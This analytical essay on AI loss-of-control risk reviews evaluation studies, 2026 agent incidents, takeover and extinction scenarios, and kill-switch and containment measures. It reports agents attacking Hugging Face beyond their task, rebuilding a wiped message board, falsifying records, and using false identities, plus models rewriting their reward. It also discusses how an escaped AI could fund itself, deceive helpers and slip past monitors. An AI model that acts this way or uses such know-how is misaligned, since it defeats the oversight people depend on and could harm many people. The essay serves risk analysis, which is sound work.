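Unlike individual incidents, deliberate tests can show how often models fail. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put 13 models through 400 simulated cases. They counted a failure only if the model achieved a harmful objective and a monitor, the older model GPT-4.1, did not notice. They also scored each model separately for misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and skill at evading monitoring, and multiplied the three scores. The product had a correlation of 0.84 with the models' failure rates. Ability alone did not explain the differences, since GPT-5.2 failed much less often than the similarly capable Gemini 3 Pro. But the researchers built the simulated cases from the same list of traits they scored, which makes a high correlation less surprising. As they point out, real loss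 of control becomes fully observable only once it may be too late to reverse, so nobody can safely check the score against real cases.

A failure rate from such a test is not p, because the test counts simulated failures, not escapes, and consists of situations designed to bring out misbehaviour. After the July attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model breaks into other systems while working on ExploitGym. The rate of break-ins could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. A test rate can therefore be far higher than the rate in ordinary use.

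A test can also underestimate how often AI systems act outside their limits. The attack on Hugging Face arose from thousands of agents running at the same time for days, many of them on impossible tasks. A test that runs one agent at a time might have found no sign of this behavior.

The rate of break-ins in records of actual use depends on which records one counts. Anthropic first found three break-ins among roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, or one in 47,000. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found four, or one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, but only 2% of those transcripts showed possible signs of internet access, so in most of them Claude had no opportunity to break into anything.

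The rates are even harder to interpret if models can tell that they are being tested. Some studies in the review by Uuk and colleagues report that models can recognise an evaluation, though the evidence is mixed. The measured rate is too low if a model behaves better when a situation looks like a test, and too high if it takes more risks because nothing real appears to be at stake. A lower rate for a new model than for its predecessor could therefore reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both.

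### How strong the experimental evidence is

Because of problems like these, Uuk and colleagues used no term stronger than "weakly plausible" in their review of 19 studies, all of models from mid-2025 or earlier. Some studies covered more than one of the eight properties, so the review contains 25 assessments.

| Property | Meaning | Assessments | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Planning and acting without human direction | 3 | Weakly plausible |
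| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | 2 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralization | Pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only in training | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in the way developers score it | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 | Weakly plausible |
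| Situational awareness | Knowing what it is and what situation it is in | 6 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs to achieve something | 7 | Weakly plausible |

Three of the researchers independently rated each study on three kinds of validity and settled disagreements by majority vote. Construct validity is whether a study measures the property it is meant to measure. For example, a model that seems to recognise a test may only have memorised published questions. Content validity is whether the study covers the whole property, and external validity is whether its results would carry over to real use. A study rated insufficient on any of the three counted as speculative. If its ratings were mostly "proceed with caution", the property was classed as weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on the results. Mostly "reasonable" ratings would have made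 it highly plausible or highly implausible.

"Weakly plausible" therefore means that the evidence points towards a property but has serious weaknesses. For loss of control as a whole, the phrase only summarises the verdicts on the separate properties, because nobody has a tested model of how they combine. Only one study was good enough for a "highly" verdict, and it gave evidence against situational awareness.

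External validity was the most common weakness, and no study was rated "reasonable" on it. In one study of self-preservation, models faced an invented crisis in which a harmful act was the only way to preserve their goal, so they may just have been solving the puzzle. The evidence on reward hacking is somewhat more worrying. Models trained on tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on sometimes later rewrote their own reward, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened in less than 1% of cases, but further training did not eliminate it.

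The verdicts depend partly on how strict the raters are. Stricter ratings would leave strategic deception as the only property still weakly plausible, while more generous ones would make both agency and strategic deception highly plausible. The researchers also chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favours striking results, yet these studies gave only weak support. But they note that a fully realistic test of the most dangerous properties might be irresponsible to run, so strong experimental evidence may never exist.

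The incidents of 2026 provide some of the realism that the experiments lacked, since the agents attacked real targets without being told to. They strengthen the evidence for agency and reward hacking, and the invented identities in the AISI case do the same for deception. The verdict on situational awareness may be out of date, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face reasoned at length about how their test would be scored, even if they got it wrong. The incidents provide little support for self-preservation. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances, and several crashed or ended their own runs to gather information for the group. OpenAI also reports no case of an agent copying its own weights, so autonomous replication remains an open question.

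### The word "rogue"

News reports often say these agents went "rogue". The journalist Glyn Moody, writing in Techdirt, calls this an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits headlines and obscures important issues. On that view, the incidents look like software faults described in human terms, and much of the evidence fits. OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks with reduced safeguards, and its training had reinforced similar kinds of cheating. Anthropic's four break-ins followed from a faulty connection to the internet. Engineers can identify such causes and try to fix them.

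The agents' words are also easy to over-interpret. One of them wrote "OH MY GOD!" on finding the message board, but a model trained on human writing can produce such a phrase whether or not it feels anything. Uuk and colleagues cite a comparison with the ape-language research of the 1970s as a reason not to credit AI systems with human-like strategies without strict experimental controls.

Others see the July attack as an early case of loss of control. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot" and accepts that present models make loss-of-control incidents possible. Cotra, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), calls it "a major warning shot" and adds that it might be the last. Good evidence supports this reading too. Agents acknowledged in writing that they were exceeding their task and then continued. After OpenAI wiped the message board, other agents soon rebuilt it, and an ordinary software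 fault would not work around a fix in this way. Some agents also worked on falsifying the records of what they had done.

The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because faulty software can still be out of control, and premise 2 does not require a system to have a will of its own. Moody does not use the objection to dismiss the danger, since the same article reports that increasingly worried researchers want AI development to slow down. But the word "rogue" is misleading because it suggests that the agents had turned against their makers. At Hugging Face, they were still trying to pass the test OpenAI had given them. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, agents that reasoned about falsifying records were thinking about how to fool an automatic scorer, never people.

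Under Stix and colleagues' scheme, every one of these incidents was a deviation, the lowest degree. The false murder tip and the other October cases were the mildest. The four Claude break-ins, the AISI case and the wiki takeover were more serious, and the attack on Hugging Face was the most serious of all. But nothing in the accounts suggests damage near the $1.4 billion at which bounded loss of control begins, and no case came close to strict loss of control.

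Most of these cases were unsanctioned actions rather than escapes, but the Hugging Face case is borderline. The agents acted outside their limits for eleven days after setting up the new message board, and OpenAI did not stop them in that time because it did not understand what was happening. But the agents depended on test runs that OpenAI could end, and it began ending them on the day of the alert. An agent with its own weights and a computer to run them on would not have had that weakness.

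## What an escaped system would need to cause a catastrophe

An AI system can escape without killing anyone. Premise 3 is that an escaped system could gain the means to kill, and people who make the argument from one escape often pass over this premise quickly. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, observes that arguments for a sudden AI takeover typically leave out the physical steps and treat catastrophe as the default result of building a superintelligence. To fill this gap, Chin maps out a scenario from a work of fiction. Even Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, wrote that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026).

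To cause a catastrophe, an escaped system has to stay in operation, obtain computing power and money, gain influence over people or machines, and reach some means of mass harm. If nobody tries to stop it, then c, the chance that an escape leads to a catastrophe, is the product of the chances of these four steps, each assuming that the earlier ones succeeded. This makes c one in ten thousand if each step has a 10% chance, and about 41% if each has an 80% chance. The need for four steps therefore doesn't prove that the danger is small. The same planning ability helps at every step, so a system that manages the first two is more likely to manage the others. It can also retry whatever fails until somebody catches it.

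### Staying in operation and paying for it

As long as a system runs on its developer's servers, the developer can switch it off. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) reports how this might change, according to Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of new technologies. The system could rent computing power from a cloud provider or run on machines without their owners' knowledge. It could then spread by breaking into more hardware or by acquiring money such as Bitcoin.

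An escaped AI system would have large advantages over a group of human fugitives. It could copy itself exactly in the time it takes to transfer a file, whereas the group would need years to train a replacement for an expert. It could also start again from a single surviving copy. But it would have fewer places to hide, because a large AI model runs only on powerful, expensive machines, while a person can hide in any cheap room.

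John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, thinks this makes an uncontrolled spread "completely unrealistic" at present. He told Ortutay that the best models need massive data centres just to run, and that very little of the world's computing infrastructure could host them. His claim is probably too strong for a single copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which just fits in the memory of eight high-end chips with 140 gigabytes each. One copy would then need a single large server of a kind cloud companies rent by the hour. Thickstun's point is much stronger against a swarm (a large group of cooperating agents) and a system that has to keep moving as people shut it down.

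Suppose such a server costs $30 an hour. Running it for a year would cost about $260,000, which a moderately successful fraudster could pay. A thousand servers would cost about $260 million a year, and an income that large is hard to hide. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, makes a similar point in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026). Ordinary malicious software costs its operators almost nothing once it has infected a device, but AI agents need a model and the computing power to run it, which Lee calls "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". The provider of a commercial model can cut the agents off, and if they use an open-weight model instead, somebody still has to pay for the computing.

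An escaped system would be less constrained if it stole computing power instead of renting it. It could also earn money through remote work, fraud or extortion, and it would have no salaries to pay. Its main handicap is that it has no legal identity. Banks and cloud companies usually want to know who their customers are, so it would have to forge documents, use stolen accounts or find a person to sign up for it.

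### Influence over people and machines

An escaped system has no body, so it would need people to do physical tasks for it. It can hold thousands of conversations at once, in almost any language, and remember which story it told each person. Human conspirators have to trust each new member not to talk, but an AI system need not tell its helpers what they are working on, or even that they are working for an AI. Some people might help it knowingly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions that people who grow attached to AI systems may want to free them from restrictions for ethical reasons.

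Keeping people deceived for long enough is harder. Helpers talk to each other, ask to meet, and lose interest when they are no longer paid. The longer and stranger the project, the more people must keep believing a false story, and one suspicious person can expose it. The AISI agent with the invented identities ran into this problem quickly, when someone objected in public.

Unlike people, machines can't become suspicious of an AI system, but the system needs access to them. Bengio and colleagues list three features of a system's surroundings that matter: how critical the processes it deals with are, what resources it can reach, and what its permissions allow it to do. An agent that manages cloud servers has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks. People may give a system this access themselves by connecting it to a power grid or a payment network to save money.

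Malicious code can do physical damage. Chin gives the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that reportedly wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant in 2010. But Stuxnet's makers designed it for particular industrial equipment, so it is not evidence that one program could seize machinery everywhere. Capable general-purpose robots would matter more, because a system that controlled them would need fewer human helpers.

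### Reaching a means of mass harm

Very few human groups have ever been able to cause a catastrophe. Software's main advantage is knowledge, since one model can combine specialities that a terrorist group would have to recruit for separately. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because the companies' tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

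A biological weapon requires more than knowledge. Chin gives the example of the 2001 anthrax letters, one of the worst biological attacks in American history. Investigators concluded that the perpetrator had expert skills and highly sophisticated laboratory equipment, yet the attack killed five people and infected 17 others. But anthrax does not normally spread from person to person. A contagious disease is more dangerous because infected people do most of the spreading, so the number of deaths need not depend much on the size of the group that released it.

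An AI system would still need people or robots to do the laboratory work. ABC News reports that even the bioweapon scenario in a study by RAND, an American research organisation, has humans overseeing and carrying out the attack. An escaped system might find a group that already wants to kill people and could do the physical work, while the system provided the expertise. In that case, the distinction between a rogue AI and a malicious user would matter little. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that a later RAND study describes AI-enabled bioweapons as potentially catastrophic but manageable if governments, scientists, health services and AI companies develop suitable safeguards.

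### How far current systems have the necessary abilities

Bengio and colleagues list seven capabilities that could help AI systems undermine human control, but note that experts disagree about which combination would be enough and how advanced each would have to be. The table shows their judgement, published in February 2026, alongside the incidents that came to light later that year.

| Capability | Judgement in February 2026 | What the later incidents add |
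|---|---|---|
| Agentic capabilities: planning and acting alone | Agents fail on longer tasks and lose track of their progress | Groups of agents kept up an attack for days |
| Deception | Fairly simple examples in laboratories | An agent used false identities on real people |
| Theory of mind: inferring what people believe and want | No separate judgement | Little direct evidence |
| Situational awareness | Leading models are starting to show it reliably in tests | Agents reasoned at length about how a test scored them, but got it wrong |
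| Oversight evasion: getting around or disabling monitoring | Models disabled simulated monitoring in laboratories | Agents set up a new message board after staff wiped the old one |
| Persuasion | AI-written content can match human writing in experiments | Agents recruited other agents, mostly copies of the same model |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Models cannot reliably complete key steps | OpenAI found no agent copying its own weights |

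Bengio and colleagues' February judgement on agentic capabilities has held up worst. Five months before the attack on Hugging Face, they wrote that sustained autonomous operation was not yet feasible. However, a large group carried out that attack.

The later incidents change little about the evidence on replication. In at least one laboratory study, a model copied what it took to be its own code and weights to a new server. But copying files is the easy part of replication, and the models that Bengio and colleagues discuss could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing. Some of this evidence was already old in February, since the UK AI Security Institute replication tests they illustrate used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o. Those models did well at obtaining computing power but less consistently at other tasks. Newer models may do better, so the lack of a recorded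 case is only modest reassurance.

Bengio and colleagues also argued that a system would need to combine several of these capabilities, in sequence, over a long time and in the real world, and that current systems could not do this. The attack on Hugging Face weakens this judgement, because it combined planning, evasion and the recruitment of other agents against a real target. In September, Axios still cited the report for the view that present systems could not cause humanity to lose control. That view remains plausible, mainly because no agent has shown that it can keep itself running on its own hardware.

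### RAND's study of human extinction

In May 2025, RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They asked whether an AI could kill every human, leaving aside whether it would try, and did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction. They examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate.

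Vermeer's team judged nuclear war the least likely route. The nine nuclear powers have over 12,000 warheads, but the team concluded that even launching all of them would probably leave survivors. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. The team also considered three ways an AI might start such a war. A government might build AI into its decisions about nuclear weapons, an AI might deceive the people making them, or it might gain unauthorised control. According to ABC News, the team judged that strict safeguards rule this out "at present", but that this could change.

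The obstacle to causing extinction with a disease is killing the last few survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team thinks a disease could probably kill nearly everyone, but isolated communities would shut themselves off, and the AI would have to find and kill them too. The team could not determine whether this scenario is a likely extinction risk, but wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility" (quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*).

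The climate scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. People could survive ordinary climate change by moving, if necessary to the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The Sociable quotes the team's conclusion that this is "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". However, the team found it unclear what AI would contribute, since somebody would have to run a vast chemical industry while hiding its purpose and effects from the rest of the world.

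Across the three scenarios, the team found four things an AI would need: the objective of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep running without human maintenance. Vermeer says the attempt would fail if any were missing. The last is the hardest to meet, since the power stations and data centres that AI depends on would stop soon after their staff died. An AI that wanted to survive would have to wait until robots could do all their work.

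The first requirement is more debatable. Vermeer's team considers extinction implausible unless an actor intends it, but Chin thinks a takeover requires only an AI competent enough to carry out plans that end in catastrophe, whatever its intentions. The two views are compatible if killing people could be a means to some other goal. An AI that wanted resources and expected people to resist might intend to kill them, even if extinction was never its purpose. Instrumental convergence makes this conceivable, but RAND's scenarios don't show how likely it is.

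### Catastrophes short of extinction

Most of the difficulties RAND identified concern the last survivors, so they give little reason to think that smaller catastrophes are unlikely. A disease that killed 10% of humanity would fall far short of extinction but would still cause about 800 million deaths. The table shows which of the four requirements would remain for a less extreme outcome.

| Requirement | Extinction | Millions of deaths | Lasting loss of human power |
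|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Killing everyone, at least as a means | Some goal that makes mass harm useful or acceptable | Keeping control, for whatever reason |
| Control over physical systems | Enough to reach every community | Enough for one large attack | Enough to make resistance hopeless |
| Persuasion and concealment | Until almost nobody is left | Until the attack begins | Until people can no longer resist |
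| Working without people | Necessary | Unnecessary | Unnecessary while people keep working |

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that warns about such dangers, bases its main criticism of RAND on the last column. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) argues that those who seize power seldom kill all their subjects. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the population. Once in control, an AI could take as long as it needed to cause extinction, if that was its goal. The group also objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would use only the three methods in the study.

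The general point is sound, and RAND's results do not contradict it, because RAND deliberately studied only extinction. But the comparison with Rotterdam makes a takeover look too easy. The Netherlands surrendered after five days of fighting, and the bombing worked as a threat because the invading army had already overrun much of the country and could occupy the rest. An escaped AI system would need some equivalent of that army, such as robots, loyal human forces or control over something that people cannot live without. The Observatory suggests that an AI could hack banks and hire people for any necessary task, which might provide helpers but not, by itself, an army.

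### Could a swarm take over the internet?

The best-known recent forecast involves less than any of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet". A botnet is a network of hijacked devices that a remote operator controls. Amodei estimates that this could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and he expects the potential harm to grow if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary safeguards. He published the forecast in September 2026, so it covers roughly March to September 2027.

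Amodei's forecast rests on two claims. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. The second is that the agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", sacrificing themselves for the group and attacking targets unrelated to their task. Amodei combines the two by imagining a swarm with the same misalignment but greater abilities. His forecast is therefore conditional, and he describes what such a swarm could do without giving a probability that one will escape or try.

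Many security experts are unconvinced. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told Ortutay that the Hugging Face attack showed negligence more than extraordinary ability. Sabin points out that OpenAI had turned off the agents' safety classifiers, the filters meant to block dangerous behaviour. Both are good reasons not to use the attack to judge what agents could do against well-defended targets. They are less reassuring about the internet as a whole, where weak security is common. Ortutay notes that schools, hospitals and water treatment systems can take years to patch their software.

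Amodei doesn't explain how the takeover would happen, and Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin that the useful question is what "take over" means in practice. Literally taking over the internet would require an enormous botnet. DoNews' *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), a Chinese article about the forecast, reports that in March 2026 the US Justice Department announced action against four botnets that had together infected over 3 million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers. A botnet a thousand times larger would have over 3 billion devices and still not include the entire internet. Dhamani considers a complete takeover nearly impossible, partly because the internet combines so many different networks and technologies.

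The kind of device matters as well as the number. A hijacked camera can help flood a website with traffic, but it cannot run a large AI model. Millions of such devices would extend an escaped system's reach, but the model would still have to run on a much smaller number of powerful servers.

A more realistic takeover would target the few companies that everybody else depends on. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars of damage by compromising a few widely used software providers. The effects might resemble those of an accident in 2024, when, as Ortutay recalls, a faulty update from one cybersecurity firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices around the world. There is also evidence that AI makes self-spreading attacks easier to build. Researchers at the security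 company Calif used AI models to help create a worm that could take over people's WeChat accounts and spread to their contacts without anyone clicking on anything, although people directed the work.

Hundreds of billions of dollars of damage would make the event at least a bounded loss of control in Stix and colleagues' scheme, but it would not necessarily kill many people. To cause mass deaths, the attack would have to cut off things people need to survive, such as electricity, clean water, medical care or food deliveries, for longer than reserves, backup generators and manual workarounds could last. The 2024 outage affected hospitals but was far too brief to test this.

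A swarm would also harm itself by destroying the infrastructure it runs on, because its servers need electricity and its agents need working networks to coordinate. RAND's requirement that an AI be able to work without people applies here in a milder form, since even a long power cut would endanger the swarm. If the swarm controlled much of the internet, it might gain more by keeping it running, because it could then steal computing power and money, impersonate people and read its opponents' messages. Such a takeover would therefore get it far through the first three steps of the chain, but the swarm would still lack a means of mass harm.

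The moderate version of the forecast, in which agents do very expensive damage through a few software providers, is credible on present evidence. The literal version has little support beyond Amodei's expectation that AI abilities will grow very quickly.

### The comparison with Pizarro and the Inca

People who think a small but clever force could defeat all of humanity often cite the Spanish conquest of Peru. In November 1532, Francisco Pizarro and fewer than 200 men ambushed and captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, although he had an army of tens of thousands nearby. Atahualpa continued to give orders from captivity, and many of his subjects obeyed them. The Spaniards could thus direct a state of millions of people through one prisoner, without having to match the empire's resources. An AI system that controlled a government's communications or deceived its leaders might do something similar.

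But Pizarro had a lot of help. An epidemic, probably smallpox, had spread through the empire in the 1520s and apparently killed Atahualpa's father, the emperor Huayna Capac. Atahualpa then fought a civil war against his half-brother Huáscar over the succession, and had only just won when the Spaniards arrived. Peoples who resented Inca rule gave Pizarro soldiers, porters and food. When the Inca rose in 1536 and besieged Cuzco for months, these allies helped save the Spaniards, who could also send for reinforcements from their other colonies. Even so, the last Inca stronghold held out until 1572.

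The comparison with Pizarro also relies on a selected case. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida with several hundred men, hoping for a similar conquest. Only four of those who marched inland reached Spanish Mexico. People remember Pizarro because he succeeded, so his success is weak evidence of how often such attempts work.

Some differences favour the AI, which could copy itself and might have a much greater advantage in planning than Pizarro had. Others favour people. The Spaniards brought horses, steel weapons and their own bodies, and they could live on local food. An escaped system would begin without any physical force and depend on machines that its opponents maintain. The Inca also knew nothing about Europe, whereas people have been writing about dangerous AI for decades.

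The comparison still has some value despite the epidemic and the civil war, because the modern world has divisions and disasters of its own. Rival governments might each hope to use an escaped system against the other, and a pandemic or a war could leave them too busy to respond. The probability c therefore depends on the state of the world as well as on the AI, and could be higher during a crisis.

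Chin uses a different precedent for a sudden loss of control, the 1973 coup in which the Chilean military overthrew President Salvador Allende. It ended 46 years of democratic rule and began 17 years of dictatorship. The state had already given the officers the soldiers and weapons they needed. An AI agent that had just broken out of a test would be in a much weaker position, but one that people had put in charge of military or financial systems could begin near the end of the chain.

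## Whether people and other AI systems could stop it

Premise 4 is that neither people nor other AI systems would stop an escaped system in time. Critics reply that the system would face governments, armies, security companies and many other AI systems, some as capable as it is. Its abilities would therefore matter less than how they compare with everyone else's.

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, summarised Bengio's essay on rogue AI in its newsletter. A reader commented that an AI able to defeat the humanity of 2023 would not necessarily defeat a humanity with superhuman or nearly superhuman AI on its side. Another reader replied that if AI systems begin to build better ones, the first rogue system might arrive before people have any comparable AI to defend them. The second reader added that a defending AI has to be safe as well as powerful, which could make it weaker than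 an attacker that needs only power.

The attack on Hugging Face partly supports the critics, since the company noticed the intrusion with the help of AI monitoring and locked the agents out. But those agents were trying to pass a test, and an AI trying to survive or gain power would probably have been harder to remove.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as one large enough to allow complete world domination, so being the strongest is not enough. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it still did not dominate the world.

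For one AI system to gain such an advantage, its lead would have to be very large, and the size of the lead depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose the leading system is three months ahead of its nearest rival. The leader is about 1.7 times as capable if ability doubles every four months, and about 8,000 times as capable if it doubles every week. Bostrom therefore thought that a single winner was much more likely if AI went from human level to far beyond it in days than if this took decades.

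The system would also have to turn its lead into money, influence and physical force before its rivals noticed, caught up or united against it. A lead in ability shortens these steps but doesn't remove them, because work in factories and laboratories still takes time.

An escaped copy has the same weights as the copies that stay behind, but they also have a data centre and a paid staff to look after them, so it starts with no lead in ability and far fewer resources. It could overtake them only if it improved itself faster than its developer improved the next model, or if the other copies joined it, were no longer running or had been instructed not to fight it. A system that escaped before its developer released it would have a lead over the rest of the world, but the developer would normally still have the weights.

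### The strategy-stealing assumption

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has given the most explicit argument that well-behaved AI systems could hold off a hostile one. It borrows an idea from game theory. In two-player games where an extra move can never hurt, the second player cannot have a winning strategy. If the second player had one, the first player could make any move and then follow that same strategy, and both players would win, which is impossible.

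Christiano applies the idea to AI roughly as follows.

1. An unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources, such as computers, money and factories. People with aligned AI systems control the other 99%.
2. The unaligned AI has some best strategy for turning its 1% into lasting influence.
3. People divide their resources into 99 coalitions, each with 1% and with AI as capable as the unaligned one.
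4. Each coalition copies the unaligned AI's strategy.
5. All 100 parties now have the same resources and the same strategy, so each can expect the same share of influence. The unaligned AI gets 1% and people get 99%.

The strategy-stealing assumption is that any strategy that works for an unaligned AI would also work for everyone else if they copied it. People might do even better than this, because their coalitions can cooperate to shut the AI down.

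"Expect" has its statistical meaning here, so an expected share of 99% could mean that people are sure to keep 99% of their influence, or that they have a 99% chance of keeping all of it and a 1% chance of losing all of it. In the second, winner-takes-all case, c, the chance that an escape leads to a catastrophe, is about equal to the escaped system's share of the world's resources. If that share were a millionth, c would be one in a million, and even one such escape every year would create only about a 0.01% chance of a catastrophe within a century. If the assumption held, it would be a strong answer to the argument from one escape.

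But the assumption is about influence over the long-term future, and people could keep that influence even if most of them died. Krueger points out that the fighting might tear the Earth apart. He says Christiano hopes that, in the worst case, aligned AI could store human minds on a computer until the conflict was over. Krueger calls this "dodgy", and few people would say it had avoided a catastrophe.

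### Where copying could fail

Some attacks can't be countered by copying them. If an unaligned AI releases an engineered disease, the other 99 coalitions gain nothing by releasing 99 more. They need vaccines, protective equipment and clean air, which may cost far more than the disease did. If defending against an attack costs k times as much as carrying it out, the defenders need at least k times the attacker's resources. With 99% of all resources, they can afford a defence that costs up to 99 times as much as the attack. If the attacker has only a millionth of all resources, they can afford one that costs almost a million times as much. However, money can't always buy a defence in time, and the attacker chooses when to begin.

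Rules may also hold defenders back. An aligned system has to obey the law, respect property and wait for approval, while an unaligned one can lie, steal and threaten. If people accept only strategies they understand, their AI systems may have to reject the best ones. Krueger suspects that AI systems limited to simple, predictable instructions might lose to an opponent that acts at superhuman speed. But he also asks whether winning would mean racing to hand power to other AI systems, and whether people would then have to keep building stronger ones indefinitely in case a rogue one was still hiding. On the other hand, following the rules lets defenders rent data centres openly, call the police and ask a bank to freeze an account.

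Another weakness is that the 99 coalitions may not all stay on the same side. If copies of one model share a flaw, whatever turned the first copy against people could turn others too. If 50 of the coalitions rely on models with the attacker's flaw and all 50 defect, the unaligned side has 51% of the resources. People could switch off every suspect copy first, but they would then lose about half of their defence. The Hugging Face case shows that this kind of recruitment is possible, although those agents had mostly the same weights and were also trying to solve the same problem.

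The argument also assumes that people know how to build aligned systems as capable as the unaligned one. If they don't, the unaligned AI can use methods that nobody on the other side can copy safely. Strategy stealing is therefore a good reason to doubt that one escaped system would defeat a world full of reliable AI, but it offers little reassurance if all the world's AI systems are somewhat unreliable.

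### Switching it off

If people can cut off an escaped system's computers, they might not need to outfight it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that no single switch can shut down a powerful AI system, because such systems run across many machines. Companies are building several layers of protection instead.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI changed how it responds to alerts from the AI monitor that reads its agents' written reasoning. Staff must now pause the activity behind an alert unless they can identify it as a false alarm within 30 minutes. Pausing by default is sensible, because in July the agents went on for days while nobody understood what they were doing. OpenAI also wants to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases.

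Such a rule is useless if the monitor misses the behaviour. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten. Anthropic had designed these attacks specially, so the result does not mean half of real misbehaviour would go unseen. But a capable system that wanted to escape would also choose its method carefully.

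Other switches cut off something an agent needs. The software company MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks an agent's credentials, and says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That could stop an agent that depends on its owner's accounts, but not one that has stolen other credentials. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a more thorough measure, building advanced chips that run only with a valid licence. An escaped system could then lose its computing power wherever it went. For this to work, every country with access to the technology would have to ensure that all cutting-edge chips had the mechanism, and engineers would have to make it much harder to bypass than current versions.

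### Managing an incident

Gruetzemacher divides the response to a loss of control into containment and neutralization. Containment means cutting the AI off from the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electric power it needs to operate. Neutralization means removing the threat before people restore those services. If they skip this step, dormant copies on scattered devices can start again as soon as the power and the network return. A system that can wait therefore has an advantage, because each day of containment harms people while a dormant copy loses little.

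The right response also depends on the cause. If many AI systems are interacting in a harmful way that none of them intended, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, automatic interruptions like the trading halts on a stock exchange. Breaking the connection may end the problem. An AI that deliberately resists people will adapt, so people need a planned series of increasingly strong measures. These begin with closer monitoring and isolation, continue with shutting down networks and denying the AI computing power, and end with shutting down power and production. The final measures could themselves cause a catastrophe, so Gruetzemacher reserves them for preventing a worse one.

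The July attack does not fit either category well. The agents were not trying to undermine human control, but they built a new message board after losing the old one, so a single automatic interruption might not have been enough. Gruetzemacher also leaves detection and verification out of the framework, and these were the main difficulty in July, since OpenAI could stop its agents quickly once it knew what they were doing.

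### RAND's last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers what the United States could do, alone and at short notice, against a rogue AI that has already spread around the world and threatens humanity or the survival of the US government. Vermeer, who also led RAND's extinction study, examines a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the internet, and two types of specialised AI.

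| Measure | How it would work | Cost | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Nuclear explosions in space damage electronics on the ground | Ruined power grids and communications, and perhaps nuclear retaliation | Buildings may shield the computers |
| Internet shutdown | The AI cannot spread or coordinate its copies | Severe disruption of finance, public safety and infrastructure | The AI may find other routes |
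| "Digital vermin" | Self-copying programs use up the AI's computing power | The programs may be hard to remove afterwards | The AI may learn to destroy them |
| "Hunter/killer" AI | It finds the rogue AI's copies and deletes them | It could escape control itself | Limits that keep it safe may make it too weak |

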